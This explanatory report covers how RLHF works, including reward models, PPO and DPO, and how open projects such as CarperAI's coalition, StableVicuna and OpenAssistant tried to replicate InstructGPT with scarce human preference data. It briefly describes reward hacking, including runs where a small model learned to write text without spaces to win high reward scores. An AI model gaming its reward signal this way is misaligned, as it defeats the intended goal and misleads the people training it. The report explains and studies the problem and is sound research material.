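# Open-source replication of RLHF and access to human preference data

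## What is RLHF, and what is needed to reproduce it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A person reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. Developers use thousands of these judgments to train a second model to score answers, then train the language model to write answers that get high scores. OpenAI used RLHF in 2022 to build InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, and other developers soon adopted it for their own assistants.

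OpenAI and others have published the algorithms, and free code for them is easy to find. The main ingredient, human preference judgments, is harder for outside groups to get. Companies pay for these judgments and mostly keep them private. They also collect them on their own models' answers, so data collected for one model may work poorly for another.

### Base models and instruction tuning

RLHF starts from a base model, which has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The model acquires a lot of knowledge this way, but it doesn't reliably answer requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, gives an example. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, OpenAI's base model GPT-3 produced more story assignments.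 This is a plausible continuation of a page of writing exercises, but it doesn't give the user the story they asked for.

The first step is instruction tuning, in which developers collect example prompts with good answers and continue training the model on them. Many papers call this supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. The training objective is still next-token prediction, but usually only the tokens of the answer count towards it. The model therefore learns how to respond and not how to ask, as Lambert puts it in *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF.

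Writing good example answers by hand is slow and expensive, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there may be no single correct answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta reports checking 180 examples and finding that the instruction-tuned model's answers were often as good as those written by contractors. Meta stopped buying written answers at 27,540 and put more of its annotation effort into comparisons, eventually gathering 1,418,091.

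### Comparisons and the reward model

Preference data is a collection of comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two answers to it, and a judgment of which is better. People can't judge every answer the model writes during training, so developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which can score any answer. They usually build the reward model from a language model by replacing its output layer with one that produces a single number.

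The labels contain no scores, only choices, so there has to be a rule that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired contests. If the reward model gives answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to prompt $x$ the scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

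Suppose the first answer scores 1.5 and the second scores 0.5. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a labeller picks the first answer. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the answer the labeller preferred and $y_l$ for the other, the loss on one comparison is

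$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

If the labeller in the example picks the first answer, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31. If the labeller picks the second, it is $-\log 0.27$, or about 1.31. A reward model that gives both answers the same score has a loss of about 0.69 whichever is picked. The unexpected label also changes the scores more, because the gradient with respect to the score difference is proportional to the probability the model gave to the answer that was not picked. That probability is 0.73 when the labeller picks the second answer and 0.27 when the labeller picks the first.

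The formula allows for disagreement among labellers, but it doesn't account for who disagrees. A 73% prediction is accurate if about 27 labellers in 100 would choose the other answer. As Liu and colleagues note, the formula treats all labellers as sharing one underlying scale of quality, so if two groups want different things, the reward model learns some blend of the two.

### Optimising against the score

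In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards the answers that scored well. The standard algorithm in the original pipeline is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model in training, written $\pi$. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right],$$

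where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, normally the instruction-tuned one. The second term is a penalty for drift. Averaged over answers, it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. InstructGPT used $\beta = 0.02$. At that setting, an answer that the trained model is a hundred times likelier to write than the starting model was loses about 0.09 from its score.

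Without the penalty, training tends to go wrong because the reward model is only an estimate of human preferences. It was trained on a limited range of answers, and it gives high scores to some bad answers outside that range. Optimising for the score will lead the language model to produce those answers, which researchers call reward hacking. The penalty limits this by keeping the language model's output close to the kind of text that the reward model can score reliably.

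PPO works in small rounds. In each round of InstructGPT's training, the model wrote answers to a batch of 512 prompts. A separate network, the value function, estimated what score to expect, and the update made answers that beat the estimate more probable and the rest less so. PPO "clips" each update, which removes any gain from shifting a probability by more than a set fraction (20% here). Over the whole run, the model wrote about 256,000 answers to about 31,000 prompts, and training didn't require a person to read any of them. PPO is demanding to run, however, because it has to keep four networks going at once (the model in training, the frozen starting model, the reward model and the value function) and generate new text throughout.

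### DPO removes the reward model and keeps the comparisons

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip most of this. Their method, DPO, rests on a piece of algebra. For any reward function, the penalised objective above has a known best solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \,\big/\, Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Now write $h(y)$ for the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability of answer $y$ and the starting model's. For the best solution, solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\, h(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The term with $Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only differences, so it cancels. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss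 gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)} \log \sigma\big(\beta\, h(y_w) - \beta\, h(y_l)\big).$$

The language model now serves as its own reward model. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training has made the preferred answer about 150 times more likely than under the starting model, and the other answer about 150 times less likely, the bracket is about 1, which gives the 73% from the earlier example.

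DPO needs no separate reward model, value function or text generation during training, which makes preference training feasible for groups that could not run PPO. Somebody still has to judge which answers are better, because the loss is an average over triples of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. In one respect DPO depends more on these judgments, because standard DPO trains only on answers that somebody has already compared, whereas a trained reward model can score any number of new ones.

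### InstructGPT as the reference case

Replications are still usually measured against InstructGPT because Ouyang and colleagues described its three datasets in unusual detail.

The instruction-tuning set had 12,725 training prompts with written answers. Contractors wrote 11,295 of the prompts, and OpenAI's customers submitted the other 1,430. The researchers made several examples from some of the contractors' instructions, so the set had fewer distinct instructions than prompts.

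The reward-model set had 33,207 training prompts, four-fifths of them from customers. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36, for a total of roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million before the researchers dropped ties. Comparisons from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They prevented this by keeping each prompt's comparisons in the same batch.

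For PPO there were 31,144 prompts, all from customers and with no human labels.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the work through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, an annotation firm (a company that recruits and manages people to write, rate or compare answers for AI developers). Candidates took a screening test, which included how often they agreed with the researchers' own rankings. Those who passed agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, which produced no training data and took no screening test, agreed on 77.3%. These figures set a rough limit on how well a reward model can predict labellers' choices. In a test with separate groups of labellers, reward models predicted the choices of the people who had trained them 72.4% of the time and those of other labellers 69.6%, about as well as another labeller would have.

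RLHF became famous because labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. The test prompts came from people who were already using InstructGPT models, which favours InstructGPT, but the results changed little on prompts written for GPT-3. Labellers who had produced no training data also had similar preferences to those who had.

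A less famous result in the same paper bears more directly on open replication. The researchers also tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large public collections of language tasks phrased as instructions, using about a million examples from each. Labellers preferred the resulting models to OpenAI's own instruction-tuned baseline less than 30% of the time, even though the baseline was trained on fewer than 13,000 examples. The public collections consisted largely of tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and short question answering, while OpenAI's customers mostly wanted the model to write something or suggest ideas. The test prompts resembled OpenAI's private training data, which favoured its baseline, but they also resembled what people actually asked for.

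### Why comparisons do not transfer well

The answers in a comparison are written by particular models. In reinforcement learning, data is strictly on-policy if it comes from the model exactly as it stands at the update. People who work with preference data use the term more loosely. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert applies it to data from the current family of models. Here, on-policy data likewise means comparisons between answers written by the model in training or a close relative.

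A mismatch between the model that wrote the compared answers and the model being trained could do harm. Suppose the answers came from a weak model that often stops halfway. Labellers will tend to choose the longer answer because it is finished, and the reward model will learn that length is good. A stronger model finishes all its answers, so length is a poor guide to their quality, but the reward model will still score longer answers higher and PPO will produce padding. With DPO, if the model would not have written either answer in a pair, learning which is better gives it little information about the answers it does write.

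OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warns that the reward model's inputs shift as the trained model moves away from the one that produced the samples. OpenAI therefore kept sending new samples to labellers during training and retrained the reward model 19 times. This mattered for summarisation but made no important difference on simpler style tasks. *Llama 2* reports that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on answers from a newer version of the chat model. Meta therefore collected comparisons in weekly batches, on a larger scale than OpenAI, and gathered fresh ones with the latest model before each new round of tuning.

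A reward model's accuracy can fall sharply within months. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the models behind its social chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A reward model trained on comparisons up to 23 September 2024 picked the labeller's choice 72.5% of the time on that month's batch, but only 56% to 58% of the time on batches from October, November and December. On comparisons made during live conversations, its accuracy fell from 61% to between 50% and 51%, where chance is 50%. A reward model also trained on the newer batches scored 74% on December's ordinary comparisons and 67% on the live ones. The conversations changed over those months as well as the chat models, so the whole fall cannot be attributed to the change of model. This distinction may not matter much to anyone hoping to reuse old comparisons, because their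 prompts will differ too.

Comparisons collected by other people can still be useful. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from its instruction-tuned models and only some from the later PPO models, and the method still worked. Meta mixed public preference datasets with its own and saw no harm. Rafailov and colleagues expected DPO users to download public data. As a partial fix when the model that wrote the answers is unavailable, they suggested first training the new model on the preferred answers, so that it starts out closer to them.

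Downloading a finished reward model is a less reliable shortcut. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, used PPO to train the same open model with each of 17 reward models. Some of the highest scorers on the benchmark produced little or no improvement, and these were built on a different model family from the model being trained. Instead of reusing a good reward model, the paper recommends following its recipe to train a new one, which requires preference comparisons.

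### What a replication needs

The table sets out the ingredients as InstructGPT used them and what an outside group can get now.

| Ingredient | In InstructGPT | Available to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only through its own service | Yes: many downloadable models |
| Training code | Settings given in the paper's appendix | Yes: for example the Open Instruct library |
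| Compute | 60 petaflop/s-days for the largest PPO model | For hire |
| Prompts | Mostly real requests from customers | In part: public collections, but not OpenAI's |
| Labelling instructions | Revised throughout the project | In part: OpenAI published those for its final evaluation |
| Comparisons | Rankings by about 40 contractors | In part: public datasets, but not OpenAI's |
| Evaluation | Labellers' choices on unseen customers' prompts | Automatic benchmarks, yes; the original test, no |

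Compute is less of an obstacle for a group that starts from someone else's base model, because pretraining takes by far the largest share. Ouyang and colleagues put the pretraining of GPT-3 at 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations per second. The PPO run took less than 2% as much compute as pretraining, and instruction tuning took only 4.9 petaflop/s-days.

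Reproducing RLHF requires prompts, which are easy to overlook. InstructGPT's prompts came from people trying out a working product, whom OpenAI had told that it might train on what they typed. A university group has no such product to collect prompts from, and the InstructGPT paper prints invented examples instead of the real ones. Modern recipes also need many more prompts. Lambert gives example budgets of about a million for instruction tuning, another million for preference training (the two can overlap), and 10,000 to 100,000 for a final stage of reinforcement learning.

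The labelling instructions OpenAI published were for the final evaluation. They tell labellers that for most tasks, being truthful and harmless matters more than being helpful. When the same people labelled the training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first. The researchers also settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room, and those decisions affected the labels. Applying the published instructions to the same answers would therefore produce a somewhat different dataset, and so a different model.

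Benchmarks such as *RewardBench 2*, which has 1,865 prompts in six areas, can test whether a reward model picks the right answer out of four. However, the main finding about the 1.3-billion-parameter model concerned what people preferred, so checking it requires new human evaluations.

### Open-weight and fully open models

How much of this a replication can reuse depends on what the developer releases, and releases called "open" vary widely. An open-weight model is one whose weights (the numbers that training produced) anyone can download. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and recipe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classes Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as open-weight, and notes that most models people call open source are also open-weight. *Instella* (2025), the report on a family of fully open 3-billion-parameter models, lists OLMo and SmolLM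 as other fully open models. It argues that when developers hide the data, others cannot reproduce the model, easily check whether test questions leaked into training, or study how the mix of data affects the result. *Puro-2B* (2026) prefers the term "open-recipe" for a release that lets others reconstruct how the developers built the model.

Fully open releases are less common than those with only open weights, but they are not rare. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, divided its selected releases into 27 with only open weights and 14 that outsiders could essentially reproduce. The sample did not include every release, and the study did not cover the later training stages, which matter for RLHF. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) is about as open as any current release. Its weights and code have a permissive licence, all its training datasets are public,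 and its instruction-tuning mixture is published as a single collection. However, users must accept a use policy before downloading it, and the safety report's strictest category of openness allows no restrictions on use.

An open-weight model is enough as a starting point for RLHF, but it does not show how its developer did the preference training, because the developer does not release the comparisons. A fully open model does show this, but its developers can publish only data they have and are allowed to share, which has tended to exclude new human judgments. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Many teams new to RLHF use a ready-made reward model or AI feedback (preference judgments from another language model) instead of human comparisons.

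## What happened when open projects tried to reproduce InstructGPT?

Open projects began trying to reproduce InstructGPT in late 2022. They had working RLHF code almost immediately, but few human comparisons to train on. One coalition planned to collect new comparisons with help from an annotation firm, but there is no sign that it released any. Other projects used existing datasets or recruited volunteers, with mixed results. Projects succeeded most clearly on narrower tasks for which OpenAI or Anthropic had already published comparisons.

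### CarperAI's coalition

In October 2022, about six weeks before ChatGPT came out, CarperAI released trlX, a free library for RLHF. CarperAI was the newest lab in EleutherAI, a research collective that had already released a 20-billion-parameter language model. CarperAI described trlX as the first public RLHF code that could train models with billions of parameters.

trlX handles the reinforcement learning step. The user supplies a model and a way to score its answers, which can be very simple. One example in CarperAI's *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, the library's documentation, trains GPT-2 with a one-line function that counts how often "cats" appears in its text. This is enough to check that the code runs. A useful assistant, though, still needs a reward model trained on comparisons.

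A week after the release, CarperAI announced a coalition to build an open model that would follow instructions as InstructGPT did. The partners divided up the work:

- EleutherAI and Multi, a startup working on business automation, would train the model.
- Scale AI, one of the two companies through which OpenAI had hired InstructGPT's labellers, would help collect the human feedback. So would Humanloop, a startup that specialised in adapting language models to such feedback.
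- Hugging Face, which runs a widely used website for sharing open models, would host the result.

Habib, Humanloop's chief executive, wrote in *Humanloop partners with Stability AI to build the first open-source InstructGPT* that the model would have 70 billion parameters and that its makers would train it from scratch on a supercomputer belonging to Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. The coalition seemed to have strong backing, as Stability AI announced $101 million in new funding in the same week that TechTarget's *AI groups work to tune, release large language models* covered the plan.

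Training from scratch made this a much bigger job than adding RLHF to an existing model. Both announcements called the planned model "chinchilla-optimal", after a 2022 DeepMind study of how to divide a computing budget between model size and training text. People usually take that study to recommend about 20 tokens per parameter, or 1.4 trillion tokens for a model of this size. At the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, pretraining would have needed roughly 6,800 petaflop/s-days, nearly twice as much as GPT-3 and more than a hundred times as much as InstructGPT's largest PPO run.

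There is no public record of a release of the 70-billion-parameter model, or of any human feedback Scale AI and Humanloop collected for it. No partner seems to have explained what happened. It isn't clear whether the two companies collected any comparisons, or whether the project stopped before it needed them.

Later publications are consistent with this. In April 2023 Stability AI presented a different and much smaller model, StableVicuna, as the first large-scale open chatbot trained with RLHF. Lambert also called it the first RLHF model in *Aligning open language models*, a 2024 lecture on the history of open chat models. In their own paper on trlX, published in December 2023, CarperAI's researchers used other organisations' public comparisons and trained models of up to 20 billion parameters. Stability AI and CarperAI did release a 70-billion-parameter model in July 2023, but it was not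 the promised one. It was built on Meta's Llama 2, and Stability AI's *Meet Stable Beluga 1 and Stable Beluga 2* (2023) describes supervised tuning on machine-written examples, with no human feedback.

### StableVicuna and its borrowed data

CarperAI's StableVicuna had 13 billion parameters and used the full three-stage recipe. CarperAI started from Vicuna, a version of Meta's LLaMA that other researchers had tuned on users' conversations with ChatGPT. It then did more instruction tuning on three datasets, OpenAssistant Conversations, GPT4All and Alpaca. Volunteers wrote the first, and OpenAI's models wrote the answers in the other two, 437,605 in GPT4All and 52,000 in Alpaca.

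The reward model's training data also came from three places. Stability AI lists 7,213 preference samples from OpenAssistant, 160,800 from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and 348,718 from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, in which preferences are inferred from Reddit votes. About two-thirds of the 516,731 samples are therefore based on Reddit votes. None of the listed data came from Scale AI or Humanloop.

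StableVicuna's preference data compares well with InstructGPT's in size, but the two differ in what people compared. OpenAI's labellers mostly judged its own models' answers to its customers' requests, under a single set of instructions. StableVicuna's reward model was trained on judgements from three groups of people with different aims, none of whom had judged Vicuna's answers.

It is hard to tell how much the RLHF stage helped. Stability AI published benchmark results comparing StableVicuna with other chatbots of similar size, but CarperAI's *StableVicuna-13B*, the model's documentation, says its developers had not studied how the tuning affected its behaviour or toxicity. The documentation also lists GPT-4 as the source of the GPT4All answers, while the announcement lists GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it gives a larger size for the Stanford dataset than the announcement does. Anyone wanting to repeat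 the training would have to work out which description was right.

StableVicuna also depended on OpenAI more than its open release might suggest, because much of its instruction tuning was distillation (training one model on another's outputs). In *Opening up ChatGPT*, a survey of 15 open alternatives to ChatGPT, Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse (2023) objected to distillation in general. They argued that it takes advantage of the human labour that went into the source model, and that its effects on a large scale were unknown.

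### OpenAssistant and its volunteers

OpenAssistant, a project run by the open-data group LAION, tried to get around the shortage by asking the public to build a dataset. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings, from more than 13,500 volunteers. People wrote all but 8,576 of the messages. The project released everything under a permissive licence.

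The conversations in the dataset form trees. One volunteer writes an opening prompt, and several others each write a reply as if they were the assistant. More volunteers then continue from any of those replies, so one prompt can lead to many conversations. The project's website split the work into small tasks, such as writing a single message, checking one for spam, or ranking the assistant replies to the same prompt. A volunteer could do one task and leave the rest of the tree to others.

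Several people ranked each set of replies, and they often disagreed. The project used a variant of Tideman's method, a voting system, to combine their rankings. The method compares every pair of replies and accepts the results with the clearest majorities first. It skips any later result that would create a loop, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. To encourage careful work, the website gave volunteers points when others ranked their replies highly. Moderators used a "Trollboard" to find the people whose messages had attracted the most complaints.

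The headline totals make the dataset look larger than it is for RLHF. Only 10,968 of the 66,497 trees were complete, and 52,159 were just an opening prompt with no replies yet, because volunteers particularly liked writing those prompts. CarperAI took only 7,213 preference samples from the dataset for StableVicuna, compared with InstructGPT's 33,207 ranked prompts.

The volunteers were also an atypical group of users. Of the contributors the project surveyed, 89.1% were men, and the median age was 26. A small number of very active people supplied a large share of the messages, so the dataset reflects their tastes more heavily. Even so, in 2024 Lambert still described it as the only human dataset of its size that anyone had released.

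Kilcher and colleagues used the data to train a 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, first with instruction tuning alone and then with RLHF as well. They compared the two on four automatic tests:

| Test | Instruction tuning only | With RLHF | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding, average score | 68.03 | 68.51 | not given |
| Chat contests, Elo rating | 979 | 1068 | 1110 |
| OpenAI Evals, a mixed set of tasks | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
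| HumanEval, programming problems | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.72 |

RLHF clearly helped only in the chat contests, where an 89-point lead means winning about 63% of the time under the usual Elo formula. The RLHF model's programming score fell by a quarter. The chat ratings are also hard to trust. Another of the project's models, trained without RLHF, was rated 1192, above ChatGPT, but scored only 0.26 on OpenAI Evals. The researchers note that different tests put different models on top.

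InstructGPT's labellers had preferred its RLHF models much more consistently. Kilcher and colleagues suggest that the way they collected their comparisons explains at least part of the gap. OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked replies written by other volunteers, whereas OpenAI's labellers ranked a model's answers. The project used these rankings because it was already collecting them for quality control. A reward model trained on them learns to tell a good human reply from a worse one, but its training data may not include the kinds of mistakes the language model makes. The researchers planned to test this by collecting rankings of their own models' answers.

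### Replications that used public comparisons

In 2020, OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using the same three stages it later used for InstructGPT, with human-written summaries as the example answers. It released both the summaries and the labellers' comparisons, which made this project much easier for outside groups to reproduce than InstructGPT.

CarperAI's code, trlX, was working within a few months. Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF*, a tutorial from early 2023, uses it to go through the whole process with a 6-billion-parameter model and 92,858 of OpenAI's summary comparisons. After PPO, the model's summaries shared fewer words with the human-written ones, as OpenAI had also found. The summaries weren't necessarily worse, because people don't always prefer the one most similar to the human-written version. The tutorial did not measure which summaries people preferred.

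*trlX* (Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues, 2023) repeated the summarisation work and also trained models for helpful conversation on Anthropic's public comparisons. People then chose between each PPO model's answers and those of an instruction-tuned model of the same size. They preferred the PPO model's summaries more than 70% of the time at 6 billion and 20 billion parameters, and its conversational answers at least 60% of the time at every size from 160 million to 20 billion. Because each model was compared only with a version of itself without RLHF, these results show that the training worked, but not that the models were as good as OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

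In the most careful replication, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce OpenAI's finding that summaries improve as models grow. They trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models from EleutherAI, with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Each model learned from 116,722 human-written summaries, and each reward model from 92,858 comparisons. They then ran PPO for a million summaries. They repeated everything with four random seeds, because reinforcement learning can succeed or fail by chance.

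Larger models did better at every stage. On comparisons held back from training, the reward models matched the labeller's choice 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% of the time, from smallest to largest. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, summaries from the best 6.9-billion-parameter model beat human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The two larger sizes also beat a 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released, though both had at least twice as many parameters.

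A language model was a cheap judge, but it might have favoured summaries just for being longer, and PPO made the summaries longer. The researchers therefore compared summaries of similar length, and PPO still beat instruction tuning alone.

Some runs with the smallest model failed badly. In two of them, the model learned to write without spaces between words. The reward model gave this text very high scores, but GPT-3.5 chose it over the human summaries less than 20% of the time. The KL penalty did not prevent this. One run reached a KL divergence of about 85. At the penalty setting of 0.05, that subtracted 4.25 points from its reward, but its total was still higher than that of normal runs. That run used the same data and settings as the runs that worked.

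Huang and colleagues list 25 details of the process, many of them too small to get much attention in a paper on RLHF. Several could spoil a run:

- Text models use a special token to mark the end of an answer, and programmers often use the same token as padding to fill out short examples. Training ignores padding, so the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues used separate tokens.
- The reward model learns to score only complete answers, so its score for an unfinished one means nothing. A fixed score of −1 for any summary that fails to end within 53 tokens solves this, and also discourages rambling.
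- Dropout, a common technique that switches off parts of a network at random during training, makes the model give different probabilities for the same text each time. PPO depends on comparing those probabilities before and after an update, so the researchers turned dropout off.
- The value function starts as a copy of the reward model. This gives PPO better guidance in its first updates.

They could not have found all of this in OpenAI's paper. The paper's formula for setting up the reward model contains an error, which they noticed by reading OpenAI's code. They worked out the rule about unfinished summaries partly from OpenAI's released model, whose summaries always ended in time. Even though OpenAI had published the code, a trained model and the comparisons for this project, reproducing it took considerable investigation.

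Huang and colleagues also used the same comparisons to test DPO. At all three model sizes, the scores implied by a DPO-trained model predicted labellers' choices less accurately than an ordinary reward model did. They suggest several possible reasons, including that DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens to represent a preference that a reward model can represent with one number.

### RLHF software since trlX

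Free RLHF code has remained easy to find, although the popular libraries have changed. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), a paper on a toolkit for training larger models, named Hugging Face's TRL, trlX and Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat as the most notable open tools. Development of trlX was already slowing by then. Its last code change was on 8 January 2024, according to a March 2025 record from Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

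It is harder to say which libraries people still maintain in late 2026. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (November 2026) cites OpenRLHF, another open library, alongside many newer training systems. It also cites trlX, so a citation there doesn't guarantee that a library still gets updates. A library's recent code changes are a better indication.

### Was data the bottleneck?

Researchers gave different explanations for why open projects struggled to reproduce OpenAI's methods, and some pointed to problems other than missing data. Liesenfeld and colleagues call the lack of RLHF data a major bottleneck for small teams, though they surveyed what projects had released and did not test the claim. Havrilla and colleagues blame a shortage of both software and datasets. Huang and colleagues, who do not list data as an obstacle, say the methods had been hard to reproduce because many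 small details can ruin a run, long answers are difficult to judge, and each experiment takes a long time.

| Project | Task | Largest RLHF model | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarperAI's coalition | General assistant | 70 billion parameters (planned) | New, with help from Scale AI and Humanloop | No release found |
| StableVicuna | General assistant | 13 billion | Three borrowed datasets | Released, but effect of the tuning on behaviour not studied |
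| OpenAssistant | General assistant | 30 billion | Volunteers' rankings of replies written by people | Better on some tests, worse on others |
| Havrilla and colleagues | Summaries, helpful conversation | 20 billion | Public sets from OpenAI and Anthropic | People preferred the RLHF models |
| Huang and colleagues | Summaries | 6.9 billion | Public set from OpenAI | Larger models did well, some small ones failed |

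CarperAI's own record is the best evidence that data mattered. It got visible results when it had suitable public comparison data. When it used the same library to build a general assistant, it had to combine whatever datasets it could find. The library was clearly good enough to do RLHF on models of a useful size, so a lack of software cannot explain the difference.

Havrilla and colleagues measured the effect of the amount of data directly by training reward models on different numbers of Anthropic's comparisons, with the same task and code. Accuracy rose by about 1.8% for every 10,000 comparisons added. The trend can't continue for long, given how often labellers disagree, and a more accurate reward model does not always produce a better language model. But within the range tested, a group with more comparisons would have had a better reward model.

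The failure of the 70-billion-parameter project is much weaker evidence, even though it looks like the most striking case. The coalition had arranged for human feedback but also had to pretrain a very large model, whereas Huang and colleagues started from existing models and ran their experiments on machines with eight GPUs. Without an explanation from the partners, there is no way to know whether feedback, computing, money or something else stopped the larger project.

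The tasks were also very different. Huang and colleagues chose summarisation because a summary of a Reddit post is a few dozen tokens long and a reader can quickly check it against the original. A general assistant has to write code, answer factual questions and turn down dangerous requests, and a labeller may need expert knowledge to judge the result. An assistant therefore needs more varied comparisons, but it is also harder to train and test, no matter who supplies the data.

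Experience mattered too. OpenAI's summarisation work dates from 2020, and the first open replication of its results across model sizes came in 2024. Besides public comparisons, outside researchers needed open models in a range of sizes, which Pythia gave them in 2023, and had to learn the details that Huang and colleagues later wrote down. The groups that tried to build general assistants in 2022 and early 2023 had less of this knowledge.

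The replications also complicate OpenAssistant's explanation for its weak results. Pythia models learned from both OpenAI's dataset, whose summaries came mostly from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's, whose conversations came from Anthropic's models. So the compared texts do not always have to come from the model in training, at least when the task is narrow and the comparisons fit it closely. OpenAssistant's replies also differed in that people had written them, and StableVicuna's Reddit data had the same problem.

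This suggests that open projects lacked a particular kind of data more than data in general. StableVicuna had over half a million preference records, but few showed people judging a chatbot's answers to the kinds of requests its users would make. A proper test would train the same open model, with the same code, on each kind of comparison separately and ask people which version they preferred. The rankings that OpenAssistant planned to collect of its own models' answers would have supplied half of what this test needs.

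## How do developers buy human preference data, and who can get it?

A developer that wants people to compare its own model's answers usually pays an annotation firm to organise the work. A small contract costs about $500,000 and lasts about six weeks. In principle anyone with the money can buy, but annotation firms have a limited number of capable workers and tend to assign them to large or famous customers. Their standard terms also often forbid the buyer from publishing the data, which matters much more to an open project than to a company.

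### Finding a vendor

Most of the public detail on these purchases comes from Lambert, who bought data while working at Hugging Face. In *Futures of the data foundry business model*, an article in his newsletter Interconnects, he compares finding a good vendor to getting Nvidia's newest chips, since both depend a lot on who you know.

An annotation firm has no stock of comparisons of a new model's answers, so for each order it has to find people, teach them the buyer's instructions and check their work. When demand is high, it runs short of people and can choose its customers. Lambert writes that vendors prioritize customers with large budgets, along with new customers that have an influential brand or might spend much more later. A large order probably costs the firm less per comparison, since it has to train the labellers only once. Famous customers are good advertising, and some vendors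 have listed customers that had never hired them.

A small lab may have to wait, or try a newer vendor that is still looking for customers. Lambert thinks these vendors mostly get started by taking on buyers that Scale AI turned away. Scale was a partner in CarperAI's coalition from the beginning, but the partnership doesn't seem to have produced any comparisons.

### The contract and the instructions

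Vendors' default contracts often prohibit buyers from releasing the data, sometimes in the small print. This doesn't affect a company that never planned to publish its data. A fully open project could still train on the data and release the weights, but nobody else could repeat the training. A few purchased datasets are public, including NVIDIA's HelpSteer comparisons, so buyers can sometimes get better terms. A small customer that the vendor doesn't much need has little bargaining power.

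A contract doesn't guarantee delivery either. Lambert says vendors have repeatedly handed over promised data only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

The buyer and the vendor then agree on instructions for the labellers. These long documents cover difficult cases and set out which qualities matter most, and outsiders rarely see them. The buyer also chooses the rating scale. A five-point scale lets labellers call a tie, while the eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of Claude made them favour one response. Developers usually reduce the ratings to "preferred" and "rejected" before training a reward model, but they can keep the original ratings for other uses.

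Buyers have to book labellers for mathematics and coding weeks ahead. If a team's model won't be ready in time, the team can't always postpone, because the vendor has already planned where those labellers will go next.

### Six weeks of deliveries

To get on-policy comparisons, the buyer keeps a recent version of its model running online. Labellers talk to it, and the vendor sends back their choices in weekly batches. Lambert says a contract typically lasts six weeks and a smaller one costs about $500,000.

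The researchers use the first weeks for calibration, checking the labels, identifying what the instructions left unclear, and narrowing down what they want. They expect to discard a larger share of these early batches because of quality problems. By the fourth or fifth week, the new data should be visibly improving the model.

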